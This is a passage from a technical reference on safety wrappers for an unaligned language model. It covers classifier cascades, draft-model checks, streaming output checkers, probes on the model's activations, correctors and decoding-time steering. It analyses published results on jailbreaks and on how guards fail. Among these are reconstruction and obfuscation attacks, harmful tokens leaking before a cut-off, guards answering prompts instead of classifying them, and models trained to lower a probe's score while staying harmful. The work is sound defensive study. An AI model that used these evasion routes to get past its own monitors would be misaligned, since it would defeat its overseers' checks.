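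A cascade saves computing power by using a lightweight classifier for easy cases and a more demanding model only for uncertain ones. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues built one called GuardChain, described in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2026). It starts with a list of text patterns that catches crude attacks in under a millisecond. The remaining requests go to LightGBM, a set of decision trees that works mainly from word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. It blocks requests that score above 0.65 and allows those below 0.35. The rest go to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics card.

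The case for combining classifiers is that they make different mistakes. On familiar kinds of prompt, only 23 percent of the errors made by Mamba and another word-frequency classifier were common to both. But a cascade benefits from this only when the first classifier is unsure:

share missed = share passed confidently + (share escalated × the second model's miss rate)

Both shares are of harmful requests. However good the second model is, it can't bring the total below the first term.

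Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on five collections of prompts it had not trained on, and its LightGBM classifier confidently passed 72.2 percent of the attacks. The cascade sent about a fifth of the prompts to Mamba, which raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mamba alone scored 0.981, but 97 percent of the test prompts were harmful, so blocking everything would have scored 0.985. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it blocked about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Mamba can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in unfamiliar collections, though it is good evidence that LightGBM fails on unfamiliar attacks.

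The full cascade scored 0.911 on familiar prompts, below the 0.968 that LightGBM scored alone. Adding only the pattern list in front of LightGBM lowered the score to 0.909, so the list probably misclassified many of the prompts it decided.

The savings were also small. Majhi and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.77 per million requests for LightGBM and $6.80 for Mamba. On the unfamiliar prompts, the cascade cost $3.58. An operator of an unaligned model would save about three dollars per million requests by trusting a classifier that misses most new attacks. Escalating more requests would help, but almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so a cascade saves money mainly by passing requests that the first classifier is confident are safe, and the dangerous mistakes are among those requests. Cascades make more sense when the first check is already a competent guard and the final check is much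 more expensive, such as a large reasoning model. HaloGuard's developers suggest running their smaller model on every request and the larger one on borderline cases.

### Letting a small model answer first

An input checker often misses a disguised request because it examines only the request, not the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes giving the checker draft answers to check as well. A tiny model of 125 or 135 million parameters first writes 20 drafts, which the user never sees. Llama Guard 2 then reads each draft together with the request. If it flags more than 15 percent of them, the wrapper blocks the request before the large model runs. Refusals among the drafts also count as a warning sign.

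The method relies on a jailbreak written for a large model often working on a small one too, at least some of the time. Harmless requests almost never lead the small model to write something unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are evidence of a jailbreak. The better draft model reduced missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4 percent compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the request alone. The reduction ranged from 57 percent for one type of automated attack to under 8 percent for another. Detecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the ordinary input check. Both methods passed 98 percent of harmless requests.

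All three large models in the experiment had refusal training, so it is unclear how well the method works when the target never refuses and the draft model does. The method should still catch a plainly harmful request, because the draft model will either give an answer that Llama Guard 2 can flag or refuse, which counts as a warning. But plainly harmful requests are the ones ordinary guards already catch best.

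Disguised requests are more worrying. To attack a refusal-trained model, someone needs wording that gets past both the checker and the model's own training, and wording that defeats the training often affects the draft model too. If the large model is unaligned, the wording only has to get past the checker. Cai and colleagues argue that it is hard to find a prompt that draws a harmful answer from the large model but not from the draft model, partly because the two split text into different tokens. That argument is weaker when the large model will answer anything it understands. A 125-million-parameter draft model might also produce harmless nonsense in response to a request that is too indirect for it to follow but clear to a much larger model.

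A draft model with refusal training would also bring back some of the false refusals that the operator wanted to remove. It may decline harmless requests about sex or violence, and the wrapper would treat those refusals as warnings. A draft model without refusal training should avoid this. The better of the two tested, OPT-125M, is a base model without such training, so the method does not seem to need refusals. The 98 percent figure doesn't show whether such a draft model avoids false refusals, because it comes from ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. An operator would need to test the method on sensitive but acceptable requests, with the unaligned model in place.

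### How far to trust a guard's published scores

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations, and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 percent, and the lowest was 38.0 percent. But Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0 percent of the public prompts and only 33.8 percent of the new ones. WildGuard, which ranked second, fell from 87.1 to 41.5 percent.

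The two sets are not directly comparable, because the public one includes hundreds of easy, harmless conversations and all but 10 of the new prompts are harmful. The difference in mix does not explain the fall, though. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0 percent of all harmful prompts, which together with its other scores implies that it caught roughly 90 percent of the public ones and between 29 and 36 percent of the new ones. (The calculation is approximate, since the listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.)

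One possible reason is that the guards had seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, in training. Young suspects this but says the results cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, since many present the request as business or research, and Young wrote them expecting such framings to work. Some labels are also debatable. One published example of a disguised attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which many operators would want their service to answer. The 33.8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often Qwen3Guard-8B would catch a harmful request in practice, but it does show that a high score on public prompts need not carry over to new ones.

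An operator choosing a guard should compare error rates on new prompts, with harmful and harmless prompts counted separately. Young instead recommends judging guards mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts, which favors Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell only from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. But a guard that guessed at random would show no drop. Separate rates matter because a guard that blocked everything would get 93 percent of the new prompts right.

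Differences in the guards' policies also affect the ranking. About half of the test prompts are known jailbreaks, which Young counted as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a category for attempts to override a model's instructions, so it should flag many of these whatever they ask for. A guard without such a category might pass a jailbreak that asks for something harmless, and this would be counted as a miss.

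HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a benchmark's label, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5 percent of them. One prompt the benchmark had marked as harmful asked for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. Some corrections are clearly reasonable, but the developers judged the cases by their own policy and reviewed only the disagreements, so the corrections could only improve their score.

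Their other figures need care as well. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports F1 averages of 90.9 and 92.1 for its two models across seven benchmarks, ahead of all the rivals listed. On ToxicChat, the larger model leads the best listed rival by 8.9 points, but the paper lists Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Against the loose mode, the lead is 1.7 points. The paper also gives the larger model's false refusal and miss rates as 4.7 and 7.7 percent in one place, but 3.5 and 9.6 percent in another. The smaller model's false refusal rate is 4.3 percent, which would mean about 43,000 blocked harmless requests in the million-request example. The real number might well be lower, since benchmarks contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. An operator can find out only by labeling a sample of the service's own requests under its own policy and running the guard on it.

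Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 percent, and the text included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young counted these responses with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand. A well-built wrapper never shows the user what the checker writes, so the text itself does no harm. But a wrapper that only looks for the word "unsafe" may not find it in an essay, and would then pass the request to a model that will answer it. A wrapper that fails closed treats the essay as a missing verdict and blocks the request.

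## Checking the answer before the user sees it

An output checker can catch harm that appears only in the answer, which an input checker would have to predict from the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, where the answer drifts after several paragraphs into how to synthesise a poison. The answer can also show that a suspicious request was harmless. For example, a question about arson may produce an explanation of how investigators recognise it, which the operator has no reason to block.

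This evidence matters most when the model behind the checker will answer anything, because the output check is then the only defence against a request that got past the input checker. An unaligned model does make the output check easier in one respect, because it tends to answer immediately. In the first set of training answers that Lenin and colleagues assembled, 98 percent of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, which they attribute to this tendency in compliant models.

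### Holding the answer back or checking it as it streams

The simplest output check waits for the whole answer, judges it once and releases or blocks it. The user sees nothing harmful unless the checker makes a mistake, but has to wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports an average answer length of 607 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Anthropic's chat service. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the user would wait about 12 seconds for the first word.

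A streaming checker instead scores the partial answer after each new token, and the wrapper cuts the answer off when the scores meet a stopping rule. HaloGuard 2.0, an open guard that reads the request along with the answer, stops the answer when one token scores 0.975 or two in a row score 0.70. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a preset number. A rule that requires a long run of high scores raises fewer false alarms, but it can't stop a harmful answer that is only a few tokens long.

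Checking an unfinished answer is somewhat less accurate than checking a whole one. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version and a whole-answer version. In the scores that Lenin and colleagues collected from six benchmarks, the streaming version averaged 2.5 to 3.1 F1 points lower than the whole-answer version of the same size.

Streaming also leaks. By the time the checker fires, the user has already seen the text between the start of the harm and the stop. If that stretch is L tokens long and the wrapper always holds back the latest K tokens, then

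harmful tokens shown = max(0, L − K)

With L = 30 and K = 50, the user sees none of the harmful text, but at 50 tokens per second the answer starts one second late. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this for the most severe policies.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often harmful text gets out before the output checker stops an answer. They tested about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, and their system blocked 96.7 percent. They then cut each answer that the output checker had blocked at the point where it fired, and a language model judged 117 of the fragments harmful, or 1.17 percent of all attempts. Since at most another 3.3 percent got through unblocked, answers stopped too late made up at least a quarter of the failures.

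The cut-off can also fail. During a bug bounty on Anthropic's earlier prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output checker had flagged the answer, which made it seem that one participant had completely bypassed the classifiers. An unaligned model would use those tokens to continue the harmful answer, so the operator has to test the cut-off as well as the checker.

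Running a guard on every token takes time. Lenin and colleagues report an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token on one high-end graphics card when the guard checks 64 answers at once. Each step, which covers one token from every answer, takes 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard can keep up with a model that writes about 42 tokens per second in each conversation but slows down a faster one.

The guard's developers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They check longer answers in two pieces, one from each end, which roughly doubles the length covered. An operator who allows answers longer than that has to check more pieces. The developers did not train the guard on the reasoning that some models write before answering, so a wrapper that relies on it should not show that reasoning to users.

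### Reading the request and the answer together

A harmful answer can look harmless to a checker that hasn't seen the request, as in the earlier example of "about two hundred degrees, for an hour". Anthropic's 2025 system had this weakness because one checker read the request and a separate one read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past both checkers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the model pieces it together. Output obfuscation gets the model to word its answer so that the harm is hard to recognise, and sometimes impossible to recognise without the request.

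These tricks make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange checker. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and coded language is easier to interpret beside the request that set up the code. The checker needed no special training because Anthropic used its existing input classifier unchanged.

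But a guard that sees the request may base its output on the request alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, and only one turned harmful partway through. An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent, neither in 40.4 percent, and never only the safe one. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Nearly all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training without using their content.

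An operator of an unaligned model could easily overlook this fault. The model complies with most openly harmful requests, so a guard that judges only the request will usually be right about the answer too. But the guard will also miss the disguised requests that the input checker missed, so it adds very little as a second check. Testing the guard on matched pairs like these would reveal the problem before launch.

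Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more answers, built around safe and harmful responses to the same request, and then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. But averaging undid part of the copy's improvement at detecting harm that began mid-answer. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged model's recall on such harm was 47.6 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the copy alone.

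The score of 83.6 is probably also inflated, because the guard's developers designed the extra training data around its errors on the same six benchmarks, though they kept the test items out. Even so, the guard missed 19.5 percent of the harmful answers and flagged 14.3 percent of the harmless ones. Benchmarks are harder than ordinary traffic, but these results are for a guard that an independent operator can download, unlike Anthropic's classifiers.

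### Making the exchange checker affordable

Anthropic's exchange checker needed 50 percent more computing than the older pair because a larger model now read every answer. The company's next version used the two-stage cascade described in the previous section. A small exchange checker reads everything and sends about 10 percent of traffic to one roughly three times its size. This version cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange checker. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of three by itself, so the cascade was responsible for only part of the reduction.

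The production system replaces the small checker with a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's own internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the wrapper then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This system needs about 40 times less computing than the single exchange checker and 8 times less than the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues give these figures for the four systems:

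| System | Model guarded | Computing relative to the older pair | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checkers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange checker | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

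The attacks came from red-teamers, whom Anthropic paid up to $35,000 to break the system. They tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one such attack on the production system, and none that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

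At the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious attacks, so finding only two against the exchange checker could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is much stronger evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, although Anthropic also changed the guarded models, some of the questions and the rewards. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems against each other.

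A bounty also doesn't show what the most skilled attackers can do. Experts working outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a domain) for the two-stage cascade.

The production system flagged 0.05 percent of requests during a month of shadow deployment on live traffic, which normally means scoring requests without acting on the verdicts. That is 500 flags per million requests, and some were presumably correct, so the false refusal rate should be no higher than 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older pair flagged only 0.073 percent, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison implies. The policy was also narrow, so an operator who has to block fraud, malware and harassment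 as well as weapons of mass destruction should expect many more flags.

The 2025 figures for robustness and refusals come from different versions of the system. The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a public service. The 0.38 percent figure comes from a later version with a policy on chemical weapons, and it measures the increase over the refusals the model already made. Anthropic tested that version only against automated attacks.

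### No test in front of a model without refusals

All of this evidence comes from closed models with refusal training. Neither paper's main tests used the classifiers with a model that lacked this training.

Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing a model without refusals behind a checker when they reran a tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming. A "helpful-only" Claude, which had no training to refuse, gave a harmful answer to about 16 percent of them, and the ordinary refusal-trained Claude to about 14 percent. Adding the input classifier to the refusal-trained model lowered the rate to 2 percent, and using both the input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5 percent. The paper describes the helpful-only model as a baseline and reports no run of it with classifiers.

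Refusal training evidently did little against these particular prompts. If it mattered as little behind the classifiers, removing it would raise 0.5 percent to only about 0.6 percent. But the red-teamers had written their prompts for a refusal-trained model behind two checkers, and had often changed the question so much that even the helpful-only model no longer gave the harmful details. Someone attacking an unaligned model has only the checkers to get past and can stay closer to the original question. Because the old prompts don't test this, a proper test would have red-teamers write new attacks against an unaligned model behind the classifiers.

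### Reading the model's own activations

Linear probes are attractive to an operator of an open-weight model, who can read the model's activations in a way that the customer of a closed service usually can't. A probe multiplies each activation, one of the numbers in the model's internal state, by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The higher the score, the more the text resembles the harmful examples.

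The model already computes x, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter checker. The score is also available as the model generates text, without waiting for a second model.

A single token's score is unreliable, so Anthropic averaged scores over 16 tokens in training. It also gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. Without that weighting, the probe would have learned to flag harmless openings just because some lead to harmful endings.

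On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked well because their mistakes were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe on the request alone matched a separate classifier 2 percent of the guarded model's size, but they warned that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. The red-teaming of the production system partly addressed this, but the probe it tested was backed by a classifier.

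### Does a probe survive abliteration?

An operator might train a probe on the original model and then switch to an abliterated copy. The simplest form of the edit turns x into x − (x · r)r, where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The probe's new score is

w · x + b − (x · r)(w · r)

If the probe's weights are at right angles to the refusal direction, w · r is zero and the score doesn't change. If the probe relied heavily on that direction, scores fall most for harmful requests, because they have the largest x · r, and the probe starts to miss them. The formula leaves out any further changes the edit causes in later layers. Earlier research, cited in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which gives some reason for optimism.

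No study discussed here applied the original model's probe, unchanged, to the model's abliterated copy, which would be the direct measurement. The closest results are mixed.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models. He then applied them to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on another model's output. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the two test sets.

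*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from chat models to their base models, and the probes did much worse. AUC, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.942 to 0.717 for Mistral and from 1.000 to 0.700 for Llama. One possible explanation for both results is that a probe trained on a base model can use only signals that existed before safety training, which fine-tuning mostly preserves, while a probe trained on a chat model may also depend on signals that the later training added. An abliterated model is a chat model with one part removed, so its result could fall anywhere between the two.

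A newly trained probe is safer than an inherited one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* fitted probes to an abliterated Llama 3 8B and to a Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse, and new probes could still detect harmfulness after further fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) removed the direction that one probe had used in two chat models, and newly trained probes were again highly accurate. Information about harmfulness seems to be present in more than one direction, so losing one disables the old probe, but a new one can still detect harm.

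According to Tsatsos, training a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples, though Anthropic used far more. The operator should also reset the threshold, because AUC can stay the same while every score moves up or down. A probe trained on a few hundred examples may not be precise enough to block on its own. Tsatsos's probes, trained on 450 prompts, flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

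Each customer's fine-tuned copy needs its own probe. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour transferred between fine-tuned models with better than chance accuracy in all 30 pairings, but beating chance is not enough for a safety check. Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports that training a model to lower a fixed probe's score reduced the score but left the model harmful. A customer would need the probe or its scores to do this on purpose, so the operator should keep both private and fit a new probe after every round of fine-tuning.

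## Correcting or steering the model instead of blocking it

A wrapper that can only pass or block text turns every false alarm into a refusal. A novelist who asks how an arsonist might work gets no answer, even if a slightly different one would have been useful and broken no rule. The aligned model can instead advise the model behind it, rewrite the request or the answer, or steer the model's choice of words as it writes. Advice works only if the model follows it, which an unaligned model may not do, while rewriting and steering can override the model.

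### Advising the model

*Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. A secondary model reads each request and, if it detects a danger, writes a critique of that request. The system adds the critique to the prompt as if it came from the primary model's own conscience. The secondary model then checks the answer, and if it finds a problem, the primary model has to write a corrected version. The system never blocks anything, so every word the user sees comes from the primary model.

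The team assembled 96 attack prompts of 15 kinds, and two of its members judged the answers by hand. In the main test, each model served as both primary and secondary.

| Model | Attack success alone | Attack success with Bergeron |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.5% | 29.5% |

Mistral is the closest of the four to an unaligned model, because its developers gave it very little safety training. It was also a slightly weaker checker than GPT-3.5, flagging 79 percent of the attacks compared with 83 percent, but that can't explain the whole difference. On one kind of role-play attack, GPT-3.5 alone failed 93 percent of the time and Mistral alone 86 percent. When Mistral was the secondary model, it flagged all of these attacks. With its critiques, GPT-3.5's failure rate fell to zero, but Mistral's fell only to 29 percent.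 There were only seven such prompts, and GPT-3.5 is a far larger model that may have made better use of the critiques. Still, Pisano and colleagues suspect that Mistral detected unsafe text as a checker and then failed to correct it as the primary model. They did not test a model with no refusal training, which could well do worse.

A false alarm often does little harm when the model is advised rather than blocked. GPT-4 flagged 13 percent of 285 ordinary exam questions as adversarial but still clearly answered nearly all of them, whereas a blocking wrapper would have refused every flagged question.

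Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a checker specifically to give advice. Their GuardAdvisor labels a request harmless or harmful and writes a short explanation, which the wrapper puts in front of the request. It also comments on some harmless requests, such as by pointing out that the model has no access to live weather data. Only flagged requests need a second run of the model, so answering takes just 2 to 3 percent more time on average when one request in a thousand is harmful.

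The advice improved answers to harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini's advised answers beat its unadvised ones in 63 percent of comparisons on requests with typos and other noise, and in 69 percent on requests that tested its honesty about its own limits. But poor advice can make answers worse. When GPT-4o wrote the advice instead, the unadvised answers won 59 percent of comparisons on noisy requests.

None of those comparisons measures attack success, and the models that received the advice all had refusal training. The design relies on that training, because Huang and colleagues want the model to keep following its developer's policy, with the advice as a reminder of what is at stake. An unaligned model has no such policy to follow, so the advice would have to work as a plain instruction that competes with the user's.

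### Rewriting the answer or the request

A corrector replaces the model's answer with its own version, so it doesn't rely on the model to produce an acceptable answer. In the notation of the first section, the user receives C(x, y) instead of y, where C is the corrector.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, leaving answers unchanged if they were already good. The correctors therefore learned to copy what was acceptable and change the rest. Correcting an answer is easier than writing one from scratch, so a small corrector can work on the output of a much larger model.

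The team tested the same correctors on eleven models. With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the harmlessness of Alpaca-7B, which lacked safety alignment, improved by 47.0 percent on one set of questions and 70.7 percent on another. Llama 2 70B Chat, which had extensive safety training, improved by only 2.4 and 4.1 percent. Correction can evidently make a model without refusals much less harmful. But the corrector's training data included some of Alpaca-7B's answers, so it had already been trained on that model's style. The scores measure improvement over the original answers, not how many corrected answers were still harmful. An operator should run an output check on the corrected text, since a corrector can leave a dangerous detail in place.

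A corrector can also make good answers worse. Llama 2 70B Chat's helpfulness fell by 6.6 percent after correction on one of the two sets, perhaps because the corrector was a tenth of the model's size.

Another drawback is that correction delays the answer. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Aligner needs the complete answer before it can start, so the user waits longer for the first word. *Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The model being corrected then continues from the corrected sentence instead of its own. This may keep an answer from becoming more harmful, but an unaligned model can return to the harmful subject in the next sentence, and the corrector has to catch it again.

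An operator with access to the weights can avoid running a separate corrector. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, attach seven adapters (small sets of extra weights) to the model itself. One adapter, the router, checks the answer for six types of harm, such as violence or social bias. If it detects one, the adapter for that type writes a correction. The adapters reuse the model's stored computations for the conversation so far, so the wait before a correction begins doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer. The router's F1 score was above 80 out of 100 on all three test sets, but the system corrects only one type of harm per answer.

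The trained adapters were less impressive as correctors, since ordinary Granite models prompted to correct the same answers did about as well. This suggests that prompting an aligned model to rewrite answers may be good enough for an operator. Asking an unaligned model to fix its own answer is still just advice, and this comparison doesn't show that it works, because the Granite models were the standard instruction-tuned versions.

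The wrapper can also rewrite the request. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard that finds the words contributing most to a request's unsafe score, masks them and fills the gaps with words that fit a safe request. One of its rewrites is a request for "the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". An unaligned model will answer the new request as readily as the old one, so this method doesn't rely on the model's alignment either. However, the user gets an answer to a question they didn't ask. If the guard rewrote a harmless request by mistake, that could be more confusing than a refusal, unless the service tells the user what it changed.

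### Steering the next word

Steering acts while the model is writing. The model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, which a formula called softmax converts. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, change the large model's scores with the help of two small models, one aligned and one not:

new score = s(large) + s(small aligned) − s(small unaligned)

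Proxy tuning compares a small model before and after alignment training to find how the training changed the score of each token. It then applies the same change to the large model's scores, without altering the large model's weights.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer to a harmful request, "Sure" and "Sorry".

| Token | Large model | Small aligned | Small unaligned | New score |
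|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Sorry | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. On its own, the large model gives "Sorry" a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁴), or about 5 percent. With the new scores, the probability is e⁴ / (e¹ + e⁴), or about 95 percent. The response will now usually begin with a refusal, even though the large model's own scores still favor the other word.

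The example also shows how steering can fail. If the small aligned model misses a disguised harmful request, it scores the tokens 3 and 0, just as the unaligned one does. The difference is then zero, and "Sorry" stays at 5 percent. Steering can also fail if the large model favors complying much more strongly. If its scores are 10 and 1, the new scores are 7 and 4, and "Sorry" again has a probability of about 5 percent. An operator can steer harder by multiplying the difference by a larger number, but this also gives the small model more influence over answers to harmless requests, which can carry over its false refusals.

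Liu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had no safety training, with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models from the same family. On a test that invites the model to continue hateful statements, but does not involve jailbreaks, steering reduced the large model's share of toxic answers from 67.4 percent to 0.0 percent. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 9.6 to 32.0 percent because steering also transferred the small chat model's ability to follow instructions. Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 51.8 percent. The method needs the large model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, and all three models must share that vocabulary. An operator of an open-weight model has these scores and only has to find a suitable pair of small models.

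In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found that a related way of combining two models doesn't work well when one is much smaller. They used a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained to recover from a harmful opening, to steer Llama 2 13B Chat. Strong steering made the larger model much worse at mathematics, and weak steering did not make it safe enough.

They solve this by varying the steering according to how often the two models agree. The small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the system tracks what share of them the combined model accepts. On harmless requests the share is high, and the system chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank highly. On harmful requests the small model tends to refuse and the share drops, so the system adds the small model's top tokens to the candidates. This makes a refusal possible even if the large model ranks it very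 low. The method should suit an unaligned model, although Wang and colleagues developed it to strengthen models that already had some alignment. They also report that it speeds up generation, because the large model can check several drafted tokens at once.

Steering may work better than rewriting. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compares a steering method with a single rewriting pass by GPT-4o, on two models that handle images and text. Rewriting improved safety over the unmodified models, but steering was more accurate overall at telling safe situations from unsafe ones and rejected fewer harmless requests. However, the rewriter was a simple baseline, and the steering method's developers ran the comparison.

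Other methods train the model to change course partway through an answer. When a separate recogniser detects approaching harm, *SafeRI* (2026) switches on an adapter, and the model then writes a sentence such as "I should stop here" and continues safely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model deletes a number of tokens specified by a critic and tries again. Both methods depend on this training. A wrapper could delete the tokens itself, but an unaligned model might write something similar again.

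### An aligned and an unaligned model compared

Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, tested three defences on an aligned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and an unaligned one, a version of Dolphin built on Llama 3 8B.

The first defence cleans up the request, replaces some words with synonyms and compares the result with known unsafe prompts. The closer the match, the stricter the instructions it adds to the prompt, up to telling the model to refuse. The second adds a vector to the model's internal state in selected layers, making words typical of refusals more likely and words typical of harmful answers less likely. In the third, one small model rephrases the request to remove any unsafe intent, the main model answers, and another small model approves or discards the answer.

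| Defence | Attack success, aligned model | Attack success, unaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% → 28% | 60% → 55% |
| Steering | 38.5% → 31.5% | 52% → 29.5% |
| Rephrasing and judging | about 33% → 0% | fell to 0% |

The prompt defence removed 22 percent of successful attacks on the aligned model but only 8 percent of those on the unaligned one. Steering removed 18 percent on the aligned model and 43 percent on the unaligned one. This would be expected if an unaligned model tends not to follow a defensive prompt but can't counteract a change to its internal state. After steering, attacks succeeded slightly less often on the unaligned model than on the aligned one, which contradicts the paper's claim that the aligned model was safer under every defence.

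The evidence is limited to one pair of small models, and the undefended rates differ from test to test, so comparisons between defences are rough. Dolphin was trained on data without refusals, so its results may not carry over to an abliterated model.

The third defence puts an unaligned model behind a separate judge, which makes it the closest to the wrapper this reference describes. Its perfect score of zero is hard to interpret, because the rephraser and the judge each had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a judge that discarded nearly everything would get the same score. Wong and colleagues' main results include no false refusal rates, even though one of their two prompt collections contains safe prompts they could have used to measure them.

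### Fewer refusals, but more harmful answers

When an input checker advises instead of blocking, the harmful request still reaches the model. If the checker flags a share d of harmful requests, the share that draw a harmful answer is

(1 − d) × b + d × b′

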